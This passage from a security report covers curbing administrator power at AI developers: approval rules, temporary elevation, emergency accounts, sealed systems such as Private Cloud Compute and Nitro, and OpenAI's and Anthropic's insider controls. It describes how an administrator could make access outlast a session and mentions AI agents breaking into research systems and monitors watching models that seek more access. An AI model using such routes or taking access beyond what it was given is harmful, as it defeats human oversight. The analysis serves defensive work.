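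A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged US organizations to require a second administrator's approval in Intune for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to the alert. Microsoft gave similar advice, naming role changes and scripts as well as wipes. These recommendations suggest that Stryker had no such rule, but neither Stryker nor CISA has confirmed it.

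Requiring a second approval would probably have stopped the attackers if they had controlled only one ordinary Intune administrator account, because Intune's approval rules cover the wipe command. But they may have had more power. Reports cited by SOCRadar, a security vendor, suggest that they took over an administrator's account and then created a new Global Administrator. Stryker has not confirmed this. SOCRadar also cites a BleepingComputer report in which an unnamed source said that nearly 80,000 devices were wiped in three hours.

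If those reports are right, the attackers could have added an account they controlled to the approvers. Reinhard claims that approval would have stopped the attack "dead in its tracks", but this conflicts with his own warning about Global Administrators. The rule would more likely have forced the attackers to take a few extra steps, which might have triggered an alert or given Stryker's staff time to react. If the attackers had instead sent the command through an application, Intune would not have required approval, because Microsoft had not yet extended the rule to applications.

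### Voting on each command

Vendors' approval features usually rely on a small group of approvers and let colleagues see how each one decided. *Privocracy* (Camponês, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental Linux system in which a larger group votes secretly on each sensitive command.

The owner of a file gives Privocracy permission to use it. When someone without their own permission wants to open or change the file, they submit the command, and each voter approves or rejects it. Privocracy runs the command if

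Σ wᵢvᵢ ≥ t Σ wᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, wᵢ is the voter's weight and t is the share of the weight required. Both sums cover only the votes that Privocracy counts.

Shamir's scheme keeps the votes secret, because people can add shares without knowing the votes hidden in them. Suppose two voters both approve and hide their votes in the lines 1 + 4x and 1 + 9x, mod 11. At x = 1 the shares are 5 and 10, which add up to 4 mod 11. At x = 2 they are 9 and 8, which add up to 6. The line through these two totals equals 2 at x = 0, which is the number of approvals. Each voter also supplies a proof that their hidden number is 0 or 1, so that nobody can cast more than one vote.

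A secret ballot is valuable when an order comes from the top, because an engineer can reject the chief executive's request without her learning who refused. The exception is when the result reveals the votes, as it does if nobody approves. A majority of the voters, each with equal weight, can decide to reveal the votes on a past command, so that people can be held to account for approving something harmful. An executive who could influence that majority could use this power to find out who had refused her.

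The design tolerates dishonest voters as long as they make up less than a third of the group. Unequal weights create a further risk, because absences can make a command easier to approve. Suppose a head of security has a weight of 3, four engineers have a weight of 1 each, and a command needs 60% of the weight of those voting. If everyone votes, the head and one engineer have 4 of 7, or about 57%, which is not enough. If one of the other engineers is away, the same two have 4 of 6, or about 67%, and the command runs. AWS avoids this by counting a missing vote as a rejection, but this causes more lockouts.

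Privocracy also has an emergency mode, which can end a vote early once the remaining votes cannot change the result. With a 60% threshold, it first checks for this after receiving 80% of the voting weight.

Camponês and colleagues report that an election with 60 voters takes about 100 seconds on ordinary hardware. That is fast enough for occasional sensitive commands but too slow for routine work. People would probably need longer than that just to read the request properly. The number of messages grows roughly with the cube of the number of voters, so doubling the voters could mean eight times as many messages.

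Privocracy still needs an administrator, because somebody with administrative power has to create the account under which it runs approved commands. It also reads the threshold and each voter's weight from its settings, so a person who could edit those settings could give themselves enough weight to win every vote.

The votes have strong mathematical protection, but an ordinary program on an ordinary Linux machine acts on the result. Camponês and colleagues assume that this machine follows the protocol, even if someone is spying on it. An administrator with full control of the machine could break that assumption by opening the protected files without a vote.

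## Temporary elevation and emergency accounts

Administrators can bypass a vote or an approval rule only while they have the power to do so, so many companies limit how long anyone has it. With just-in-time elevation, an administrator requests a powerful role when a task requires it, and the system removes the role after a set period. If a company does this for every powerful role, nobody holds powerful permissions permanently, which is called zero standing privilege.

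AWS's 15-minute root sessions limit an administrator to one task, whereas a temporary Global Administrator in Microsoft's system can do anything a permanent one can.

### One elevation in Entra ID

Suppose the hypothetical AI developer moves Priya and Tom to Privileged Identity Management (PIM), the part of Entra ID that handles temporary roles. Microsoft distinguishes active assignments, which let people use a role at once, from eligible assignments, which require them to activate the role first. Tom becomes eligible for the Global Administrator role, so his account has no special privileges on most days.

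To repair the company's sign-in rules, the administrator requests the role in PIM for an hour and enters a reason. The company can set the maximum activation time anywhere from one to 24 hours. PIM may prompt him for a second authentication factor, but according to Microsoft it might not if he has already used one in that session. The company can require a fresh sign-in for each activation, though one sign-in also covers any other role he activates in the next ten minutes.

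The company can also make Tom enter a support ticket number, but PIM does not check that the ticket exists. Microsoft's *Configure custom extensions for Privileged Identity Management role activation (Preview)* describes a newer feature that lets the company's own software check the ticket and refuse the request.

If the company requires approval, PIM emails the approvers, who have 24 hours to respond. Tom can't approve his own request, and the first approver to respond decides it, according to Microsoft, so PIM's approval step can't require, say, three approvals out of five. Approvers don't need to hold any role themselves, so a board member could approve Tom's requests without becoming a super-administrator. Google's approval feature lets only super-administrators approve changes to security settings.

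After Priya approves the request, PIM gives Tom the role within seconds and notifies the other top administrators. An hour later, it removes the role just as quickly. Microsoft warns that an application may cache his role and continue to give him access for a while afterward.

### What changes for a thief and an insider

A thief who steals Tom's account between activations gets an account without administrative power. If the company does not require approval, Microsoft warns that the thief can activate the role within seconds. If the company does require approval, the thief has to deceive an approver or wait for Tom to activate the role himself. Waiting can work because the role belongs to the account, not the device, so when Tom activates it on his company laptop, someone signed in as Tom elsewhere can normally use it too. The company can prevent this with a second sign-in rule that applies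 to anyone whose role is active.

Much less changes for Tom himself. He is entitled to activate the role, and his job gives him plausible reasons to do so. Priya approves the reason he wrote, but PIM doesn't limit him to that task. In the same hour he could repair the sign-in rules and give himself access to the model weights. PIM records when he had the role and the reason he gave, which would help an investigator and might deter him.

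An executive can defeat the arrangement if both Tom and his approver obey her, or if she tells staff to bypass it, as Berulis alleged managers did at the NLRB.

### Hours of active privilege

A simple way to compare arrangements is to add up the hours in a month for which each account holds the top role:

H = Σ hᵢ

where hᵢ is the number of hours for account i. A 30-day month has 720 hours.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Hours per month |
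|---|---|---|
| Five permanent administrators | 5 × 720 | 3,600 |
| Five administrators who each activate the role twice for an hour | 5 × 2 × 1 | 10 |
| The same five, plus two permanent emergency accounts | 10 + 2 × 720 | 1,450 |

Temporary elevation cuts the total for the administrators' own accounts by a factor of 360. Someone who breaks into one of these accounts at a random moment has a 2 in 720 chance, or about 0.3%, of finding the role active. But an attacker who stays in the account for a month could be there for both activations.

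The emergency accounts add far more hours than the administrators do, but these hours are less dangerous than the same number in an account used every day, because the credentials are kept in a safe nearly all the time. The measure also leaves out access that people could get on request. If activation needs no approval, any of the five administrators can take the role at any hour, and so can anyone who steals one of their accounts.

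Many companies do not get even this benefit. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, reports that most of the Entra tenants it assesses rely mainly on permanent role membership, even when they use PIM.

### Changes that outlast the session

An administrator can use one hour of elevated access to create access that lasts much longer. Like the ConnectWise attackers, Tom could add a password to an application that already has broad permissions, then sign in as that application after his role expires. CISA recommends that US agencies block such passwords or limit them to 180 days, and limit application certificates to 365 days. Even with the password limit, one created in a one-hour session could work for 180 days.

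He could also make a second account a permanent Global Administrator. If he assigns the role outside PIM, the account never has to activate it, so the requirements for a reason, approval and a time limit don't apply. CISA forbids agencies from assigning powerful roles this way and requires an alert for every new assignment. Within PIM, an administrator can extend a colleague's assignment without approval, though Microsoft notifies all the other administrators afterwards.

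Some temporary rights become permanent by accident. Entra ID doesn't allow a group's last active owner to be removed, so if the only other active owner leaves, a temporary owner's rights can't expire on time. Privileged Identity Management keeps trying to remove the temporary owner for up to 30 days and then stops, according to Microsoft's *Activate your group membership or ownership in Privileged Identity Management*. If the group holds a powerful role, that owner may then be able to decide indefinitely who gets it.

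Changes to trust settings are often harder to notice than a new administrator. Tom could add a trusted identity source, as Storm-0501 did, or give himself elevated access to Azure, which also remains after his role expires. He could also remove the approval requirement for his next activation. Microsoft points out that people who manage Conditional Access policies can change or remove the conditions for activating a role, so Tom's company has to protect their accounts as carefully as his.

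The developer could compare its settings before and after each session and ask Tom to explain every difference. Somebody he can't overrule should make the comparison and reverse any unauthorized change.

### How a tenant can lock itself

Rules that keep attackers out of the top roles can also lock out legitimate administrators. If a company requires approval to activate a role but names no approvers, Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) sends requests to the people who currently have an active Global Administrator or Privileged Role Administrator role. Microsoft warns that if everyone with these roles is only eligible, meaning they must activate the role before using it, nobody can approve the first activation. The same thing happens if the company named approvers but has since removed all of them from the directory.

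Nobody in the company can then repair the settings, so the company would have to persuade Microsoft's Data Protection team to restore access. Naming specific approvers prevents this only if the company replaces those who leave.

CISA requires agencies to approve each activation of the Global Administrator role and forbids permanent active assignments. An agency that follows both rules would be locked out if it lost all its approvers. CISA therefore exempts emergency accounts from the ban on permanent assignments. It also exempts some accounts used by software, because programs can't go through the activation process.

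Entra ID prevents anyone from deleting its last Global Administrator account. But if that account comes from the company's on-premises directory, an administrator there can still delete or disable it. This safeguard also doesn't help if the account's owner has left or lost their security key.

### Emergency access accounts

Microsoft advises companies to keep at least two emergency access accounts that hold the Global Administrator role permanently. These accounts help when an outage stops staff from signing in through an outside identity provider or receiving a second factor by phone.

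An emergency account has to work when other systems fail, so Microsoft recommends creating it only in the cloud and using a different sign-in method from the administrators' everyday accounts. Its credential must not expire, and the organization using it should exempt it from any Conditional Access policy that could block it. These choices make the account more dependable, but they also leave fewer checks to stop someone who steals the credential.

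The credential for an emergency account is usually a physical security key, which the company keeps in a fireproof safe. Microsoft recommends storing these credentials in separate, secure locations that several authorized people can reach. The company should change the safe combinations regularly and whenever someone with access leaves. Because emergency accounts don't normally belong to any one person, the sign-in log doesn't identify who used them, so the company also needs a record of who opened the safe. It could instead give each administrator a separate emergency account, which makes it easier to identify the user but creates more permanent super-administrators.

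At least every 90 days, and after changes in IT staff, authorized people should test that they can sign in to the emergency accounts and carry out an administrative task. Sign-ins should be so rare that Microsoft's example alert goes off after a single one. The developer then reviews whether the sign-in was a drill, an emergency or misuse, and examines what the person did. The example alert runs in the developer's own Azure subscription, which a Global Administrator can take control of, so the developer should also send the sign-in records to an outside auditor.

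Microsoft's guidance provides for several people to have access but does not require two of them to act together. A company could add that requirement by giving the security key to one person and its PIN to another. AWS similarly recommends splitting a root user's password and second factor between different people.

Splitting each account between two people, one with the key and one with the PIN, makes it harder to misuse but also harder to use in an emergency. Suppose each person is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others. With two accounts and one holder for each, both accounts are unavailable 0.1² = 1% of the time. If each account needs two people, this rises to (1 − 0.9²)² ≈ 3.6%. A backup holder for every key and every PIN lowers it to (1 − 0.99²)² ≈ 0.04%, but eight people then hold part of an account. An AI developer that wants protection from its own executives should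 give either the keys or the PINs to people who do not report to those executives.

### Terry Childs and San Francisco's network

In July 2008 San Francisco lost administrative control of its computer network for 12 days because only one employee had the passwords, according to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013). Terry Childs, the city's principal network engineer, had built the network, which gave city departments access to email, databases and the internet. It had five core routers so that it could survive the failure of one. Other engineers could administer the network at first, but by the spring of 2007 the passwords had changed and Childs was refusing to give them to his assistant, who had said he would pass them on to managers if they asked.

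Childs's manager, Herbert Tong, recognized the danger but feared that confronting him would make him less productive. When Childs took extended leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to prove he had not used them. This reassured Childs, but it meant the city never found out whether the passwords worked.

Childs made it harder for anyone else to regain control. He stored the core routers' settings only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so restarting a router to reset its password would have erased the settings. He had a backup that his colleagues lacked.

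On July 9 managers told Childs that they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He first claimed that he no longer had access, then gave them incorrect passwords. Police arrested him three days later. On July 21, through his lawyer, he gave the correct passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom.

The network, which served more than 65 departments, kept running during those 12 days, but nobody could maintain or change it. The city postponed electrical work because a power cut might have erased the settings. It paid consultants $646,000 and used another $220,000 worth of staff time to regain access. A jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services, and the court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $1.5 million in restitution.

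Childs testified that he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. His argument had some support, since a defence expert testified that managers generally don't need administrative access. An AI developer might also want its administrators to refuse some orders from their superiors. But because Childs was the only person with access, he could block a legitimate decision to replace him. If several engineers had held the passwords, each could have refused an improper order without locking the city out. San Francisco adopted such an arrangement within days of recovering the network.

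### What zero standing privilege removes

Making every administrator's role temporary does not by itself reduce the number of effective super-administrators. CISA requires agencies to have between two and eight Global Administrators, counting eligible as well as active ones. This is sensible because an eligible administrator who can activate the role without approval can obtain full control at any time.

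Requiring approval makes more difference because Tom then needs someone else's help. If the approver is independent and has no powerful role, neither of them can take control alone. But the company still has to trust anyone who can use an emergency account alone and anyone who controls a program that permanently holds the role. It also has to trust each administrator during an approved session, when they could remove the approval rule.

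A company with permanent emergency accounts does not have zero standing privilege in the strict sense. In *Is it really best practice to have zero permanent active admin roles*, a post on Microsoft's forum, a customer quotes Microsoft's advice to have no permanently active assignments except two emergency accounts, and asks who would receive alerts addressed to administrators if nobody had an active role. A company can avoid this problem for PIM's notifications by adding specific email addresses as recipients.

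The developer could delete its emergency accounts and have no permanent Global Administrators. But if it then lost its approvers, it would depend on Microsoft's support staff to decide who should regain control of the tenant.

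## Systems built so that no administrator can override them

Removing a super-administrator often just moves the power to somebody else, such as the provider's support staff, and a common argument holds that it always does:

1. Somebody has to set the system up, and that person starts with full control.
2. Somebody has to repair it when it breaks.
3. Somebody has to replace credentials that people lose.
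4. Somebody has to change its rules when needs change.
5. Anyone who can do one of these things can use it to take full control.

If all five statements are true, every working system always has a super-administrator. Many ordinary products fit the argument, including Entra ID, which does not let anyone delete its last Global Administrator. But the argument rests on practical needs, not mathematics, since the 1976 undecidability result does not rule out particular systems that nobody can take over. Several organizations have built systems for which at least one of the statements is false, and they gave up something useful to do it.

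### Systems that nobody can change

Apple's iCloud Keychain stores a user's passwords and copies them between devices. For users who lose their devices, Apple keeps a recovery record, guarded by a cluster of hardware security modules. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* explains that the user signs in, responds to a text message and then enters a security code. Each module independently checks that the user has not made too many attempts, and the cluster releases the record only if a majority agree. After several failures the user has to ask Apple's support staff for more attempts, and after the tenth failure the cluster destroys the record.

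Ten guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. But anyone who could reprogram the modules to allow unlimited guesses could try all million codes. Apple therefore destroyed the administrative cards that allowed changes to the modules' firmware. If anyone tries to alter the firmware or reach the private key, the cluster deletes the key.

Somebody at Apple had full control of the cluster while setting it up, but that control ended when Apple destroyed the cards. As a result, Apple can no longer correct a flaw in the firmware, raise the ten-attempt limit or rescue a user who has forgotten the code. Nobody needs the power to replace lost credentials if the owner accepts that losing them means losing the data.

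Apple could presumably still build a new cluster with different firmware and ask users to enroll in it, but that would not open the records in the old one. The power to replace a system therefore need not include power over what it already protects. Users still have to believe that Apple destroyed every card and that the firmware has no serious flaw. They also have to trust Apple's phone software, because a malicious update could capture the code as they type it.

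Some smart contracts have no administrator. A smart contract is a program, often one that holds money, stored on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Each of these computers runs the program and rejects any result that breaks the program's rules. If a contract's developers included no command for changing it and no administrator key, they cannot alter it, even to fix a mistake.

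In November 2017 such a mistake froze more than 500,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Many wallets made by the company Parity relied on one shared contract, and nobody had finished setting it up. A user completed the setup, became the contract's owner, and then deleted it. The wallets had no way to switch to a replacement, so their owners could no longer move the money. Setup is a weakness even in a system that is supposed to have no administrator, because whoever finishes it may gain control.

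A contract also depends on the computers that run it. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and took about 3.6 million ether. Most of Ethereum's participants then adopted new software that moved the money to a contract that let investors reclaim it. A minority refused and kept the old ledger going as a separate currency. Enough participants can therefore override a contract that has no administrator, but they have to do it in public, and people who disagree can keep running the old version.

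An AI developer could use a contract like this to record approvals but not to guard model weights. Everything on a public ledger is visible, so the contract could not keep a decryption key secret.

### Repairing a machine without seeing inside it

A service that people use every day needs repairs and new versions, so its owner can't freeze it. But the owner can repair it without being able to read the data it processes.

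Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI models for requests too demanding for a user's own device. Its servers have to read each request, so encryption can't hide the content from them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that limits on an engineer's emergency access are "exceptionally difficult" to enforce while the engineer is using it. Someone backing up a failing server might copy users' data by accident, and criminals try to steal engineers' credentials to get the same access.

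Apple therefore left out emergency access. The servers have no debugging tools and no remote shell, the usual tool for typing commands into a distant machine. They also have no general-purpose log, and only the kinds of records Apple has specified in advance can leave them. An engineer can presumably restart or replace a faulty server, but a restart makes any data stored on it unreadable.

A user's device checks the server before sending it anything:

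1. Apple signs each software release and publishes its fingerprint in a public, append-only log.
2. Each server uses its hardware to prove which software it is running, a step called attestation.
3. The device compares this proof with the log.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only a small set of checked servers can read it.

If an administrator put altered software on a server, users' devices would not send it any requests, so there would be none to steal. This protection is stronger than having the company's own machines require logged software, because an administrator might reconfigure those machines but does not control the user's phone.

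Apple still has the power to approve the next release. A malicious release would pass the check as long as Apple had signed it and listed it in the log. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant update becomes available, whichever is sooner, so outsiders might see the fingerprint of a bad release for weeks before they could examine its contents. Apple also supplies the program on the user's device that performs the check. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists this program among the components whose source code the company has released, which makes it easier for outsiders to notice if a published version omits the check.

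Users also have to trust the hardware. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it, then inspects the server again at the data center while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. In case an attacker still gets into one server, Apple sends requests through another company's relay, which hides where they came from. The attacker could read a small share of the requests but couldn't target a particular user's.

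*PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls Apple's design "far better than many other existing designs", though "not without flaws". The firm's researchers have built attacks that swap a model's weights as a machine loads them. Apple guards against this by protecting model files from alteration in the same way as code. This would stop an intruder from changing the files, but not someone who could get an altered model into an official release.

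In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centers, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak users' data needs proof rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. A key stolen from one vendor should therefore not be enough to pass off a false server as genuine. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the Google hardware in use. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built the host software as open source so that others can inspect it.

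These measures divide trust in the hardware among several companies, but Apple "retains complete control" over the PCC software. Apple planned to phase in all the protections during a preview that summer.

### AWS's Nitro system

AWS also claims that its staff can maintain machines without seeing what customers do on them. Nitro is the hardware and software beneath EC2, AWS's machine rental service. AWS vice president Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that Nitro has "no equivalent of a 'root' user". AWS staff use a short list of administrative commands, none of which can read a customer's data.

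AWS commissioned the security consultancy NCC Group to review this claim. In *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the review, Redford and Kuan (2023) examined seven statements by AWS, including that employees cannot log in to a host machine, that AWS logs every use of the administrative commands, and that nobody can put code directly onto a host. They concluded that Nitro's design fully supported all seven, and that it had no emergency procedure for getting around the limits.

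They also explain that AWS accepted, in return, that a dishonest administrator can still disrupt a customer's machine. The effect should be about the same as a minor hardware failure, which customers have to plan for anyway, and quotas limit how many machines one administrator can affect. AWS can therefore let its staff repair machines without letting them read the data.

The review is weaker evidence than AWS's account of it suggests. Redford and Kuan relied on interviews with Nitro engineers and on documents that AWS supplied. They did no hands-on testing and did not check in detail how AWS had built particular components. They also left out physical security, the Nitro cards and their firmware, and the hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' machines apart. Liguori writes that no AWS operator can circumvent the controls, but the review supports only the narrower claim that the design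 gives operators no way to do so. Three years later, AWS (2026) still listed this review as its outside validation, together with its own white papers and a legally binding promise in its service terms.

In June 2026 AWS addressed part of the gap with a mathematical proof. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, by Saidi, describes a small part of the hypervisor that handles all access to customers' data. AWS proved that this code keeps one customer's virtual machine from reading or changing another's private data. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing can cover only some. But it assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into a running program, work correctly. At launch the proof covered only the operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. AWS also offered the engine only on machines with its Graviton5 processor, so a developer that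 trains on other hardware would not benefit yet.

The proof also doesn't cover code that AWS might install later. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the company can update the cards' control firmware while customers' machines are running, as long as the update has a valid signature. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes the controls on these updates. Each change is reviewed by at least one other member of the engineering team or stakeholder, and by a senior engineer from a separate review program. Only an automated pipeline can use the signing key, and it logs each use. AWS then installs the update in stages, so its staff have a chance to notice a problem before the change reaches every region.

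With these rules, an engineer should not be able to add a back door alone. A group that controlled the pipeline might be able to, and so might an executive if enough reviewers obeyed. A PCC user's device would reject software missing from the public log, whereas an AWS customer depends much more on what AWS reports about the host. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the isolation engine's source code and proofs, but customers would still need evidence that their machines run that code.

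### The internet's root key

The domain name system needs a top authority, but its operators have arranged for nobody to use it alone. DNSSEC, a set of extensions to the system, adds signatures to its records so that computers can check they are genuine. The operator of the level above vouches for each domain's key, and the chain ends at a single root key (unrelated to root users). Someone who held that key could vouch for false records under any domain ending.

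A subsidiary of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, manages the root key. The hardware modules that store the key work only when three of seven Crypto Officers activate them. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy* requires these officers to come from separate organizations, none of them affiliated with ICANN, the subsidiary or Verisign, which publishes the root's records. This makes the officers more independent than most companies' approvers.

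The officers can't use the key without help either. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* reports that other people control the safes and the hardware, and that recovering certain master material requires five of seven additional keyholders. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies at which the officers activate the key, and IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure* provides for internal and external witnesses.

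The operators gave up speed and convenience, since people must travel to a secure site and follow a script each time the key is used. Absences are a serious risk, and IANA's *KSK Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has plans for unavailable officers, a lost key and a compromised key, including when the officers cannot attend in person. An emergency plan that works without the usual people present may also omit some of the usual checks. Misusing the key through the normal procedure would require three officers and several staff to conspire in front of witnesses, but a hidden flaw in the hardware modules could allow misuse without a conspiracy.

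The root's records change far more often than the officers meet, so at each ceremony, roughly every three months, the root key signs the working keys that Verisign will use until the next one. Verisign can then sign new records every day without the officers. Whoever controls a working key could sign false records, but only until the root key's signature on that key expires.

### Whether some authority must exist, belong to one person and work in secret

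The argument that top authority is irreducible conflates three claims: that some authority must exist, that one person must hold it, and that its holder must be able to use it in secret. The designs differ in which of these claims they disprove.

| Design | Who can still change it? | Can one person do so alone? | Can they do so in secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCloud Keychain's recovery modules | Nobody, if Apple destroyed every card | No | No |
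| Contract without an administrator | Nobody, unless most of the network adopts new rules | No | No |
| Private Cloud Compute | Whoever controls Apple's releases | Depends on Apple's internal rules | They can hide what a release does for up to 90 days, but not that it exists |
| Nitro | AWS, through signed updates | AWS's review rules should prevent it | Possibly, from customers |
| DNSSEC root key | Three officers together with the operator's staff | No | Very difficult, because of the witnesses |

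Some authority must exist over a system that has to keep changing, because whoever chooses the next version can make it do anything. A system can do without one if its owner is willing never to repair it. Apple and AWS removed the power to look inside a running machine but kept the power to replace its software. That is still a large improvement, since someone who steals one engineer's account gains much less.

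No system described here needs one person to hold the authority. The root key is the clearest case, because its officers don't answer to its operator. PCC refutes the claim about secrecy. Apple alone decides every release, but it can't use one on its customers without leaving a public entry that it can't later remove unnoticed.

These designs suit some parts of an AI developer's work much better than others. A finished model being served to customers changes fairly rarely, so the developer could run it on sealed machines like Apple's. But PCC protects users' requests from Apple's staff, while the developer also has to protect its weights from its own staff. Nitro alone doesn't do this, because it shuts out AWS's operators but not the customer's. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests that customers build machine images that keep their own staff out and let a machine prove what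 it is running. The developer could encrypt the weights and release the key only to machines running an approved image. If Priya or Tom could edit the list of approved images, they would still be super-administrators, so somebody outside the company would need a veto over that list.

Training is much harder to seal. Researchers change their code many times a day, run it on the weights and look inside jobs that fail. Attestation can show which program ran but not whether it was harmless, and a logged, correctly signed program could still copy the weights. Outside experts could not review every change without stopping research, and an outside log would often expose a theft too late to prevent it.

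The root key suggests a workable division between rare, important changes and daily ones. A few times a year, the developer could hold a ceremony, with officers who do not report to its executives, to change the most important rules: who can approve releases, which machines can decrypt the weights and where the logs go. Staff would make daily changes with working keys that have narrow limits and soon expire. BTW Media argues that an automated change can be as well governed as a ceremony if it has the same separation of duties, evidence and means of stopping it. Under this division, the chief executive could not rewrite the most important rules without the officers, but she could still order a harmful training run that the rules allowed.

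## What AI developers have disclosed and whom they still trust

Outsiders can judge an AI developer's controls only by what the company publishes or an investigation uncovers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they limit access to their models, but they give more detail on how ordinary employees get access than on how they restrain the administrators who run the access system.

### OpenAI's approvals and its 2026 changes

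In June 2024, OpenAI explained how its AccessManager service handles requests for access to model weights. Each resource has a policy, strict or flexible, that determines who must approve access. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest specific roles to requesters so that they would not ask for broader ones than they needed, and people checked the suggestions. OpenAI also allowed exceptions to its security rules when research required them, as long as other safeguards compensated.

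OpenAI did not mention Global Administrators or their equivalents in Azure and Kubernetes, or explain who could approve exceptions to its normal rules. Anyone who can approve exceptions might be able to get around those rules without holding a powerful role. The company also deliberately withheld details of how it detects misuse. This makes sense because thieves could use the details to avoid detection, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether the company would catch an administrator misusing access.

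In a version of its customer security terms apparently from November 2024, OpenAI promises a second authentication factor for staff who sign in to its identity provider, periodic access reviews, and identity checks before anyone receives a new password. An independent auditor examines its practices every year. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security* reports that the company also protects its staff and infrastructure with physical security keys. These measures guard against theft but not against a dishonest administrator. The terms cover the services OpenAI sells, but not necessarily the systems on which it trains models.

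OpenAI tightened its research systems after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman explains that a group of AI agents used previously unknown flaws and leaked credentials to break into OpenAI's research systems and another company's live systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has since reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It has also isolated risky jobs, so that breaking into one should not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

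Automated monitors now watch OpenAI's most capable models when they use tools in training and testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This should help against a model that tries to gain more access, but it may not help against a person who administers the monitors. OpenAI did not explain who could change the monitors' settings. According to Brockman, AI systems also assess almost all of the company's security alerts before a person does. Whoever configures those systems therefore influences what the security team sees.

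Brockman writes that OpenAI uses its models to look for accounts with too much power and for paths an attacker could follow. Such a search can reveal accounts that are super-administrators in effect. He also wants a catastrophe to be possible only if several independent controls fail at once. Controls are not independent if one administrator can switch them all off, and OpenAI has not published enough to show whether any of its administrators can do this.

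### Anthropic and its most powerful insiders

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for critical systems to be designed so that nobody has persistent access to them. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets access for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy an advanced model, and argued that even small AI companies could adopt it. Anthropic was still putting the rule into practice at the time.

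Taken literally, the rule would abolish permanent emergency accounts, and Anthropic did not explain how a company would then recover from a lockout. The rule also offers little protection against an order from an executive who oversees both the engineer and the coworker.

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), they are meant to make models harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and weights harder to steal. The same month, Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state. Previously the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

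The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. This includes super-administrators of those systems and researchers who can ask to open the weights. The standard therefore did not require Anthropic's controls to work against the people with the most power over its models, though Anthropic may still have had good controls on them.

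The definition also led to a public dispute about cloud providers. Anthropic runs its models in other companies' data centers, and the ASL-3 standard was supposed to withstand corporate espionage teams. Critics pointed out that an executive at a cloud provider could let such a team into the building. Anthropic had promised to withstand the provider's employees if they counted as outsiders, and the critics doubted that it could. If the employees instead counted as sophisticated insiders, the promise didn't cover them, and the excluded group was much larger than most readers would expect. One critic guessed that it might number 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100.

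Anthropic staff replied that the exclusion did cover people at partner companies, but only those with authorized access to the weights, and that there were not thousands of them. They also thought the scenario unlikely and worried more about terrorists and other small groups. The critics answered that the written definition was based on access to the machines, which data center staff may have without permission to see the weights.

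Security specialists sometimes count suppliers' staff as insiders, so Anthropic's reading is not absurd. But the critics were right that the wording did not make this meaning clear. On either reading, Anthropic was trusting its cloud providers to control their own staff. Designs such as AWS's Nitro reduce the need for that trust, though the outside review of Nitro did not cover physical security.

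Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect on July 8 of that year separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation applies once AI can replace all of a developer's researchers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require limits on every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", and on the most privileged technical staff.

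The recommendation addresses the threat that OpenAI left out in 2024, an order from a company's own leadership. But Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. That argument is reasonable when applied to pausing development, but weaker when applied to limiting a chief executive's access, which would probably reduce a company's lead much less.

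Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behavior by people and AI systems. The company describes such plans as public goals, not hard commitments. Central logs would make an investigation easier, but they would also give a dishonest administrator one place to attack, so Anthropic would need an outside copy. Anthropic also plans to have at least one external party review its published risk reports. A reviewer of periodic reports depends on the company to choose much of the evidence, unlike an auditor with a continuous copy of the logs.

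### RAND's levels and the SL5 draft

In some of its recommendations, Anthropic uses the five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by RAND, a US research institute. SL1 should stop amateurs, while SL5 could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states. Insiders become an explicit concern at SL3. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons or automate AI research.

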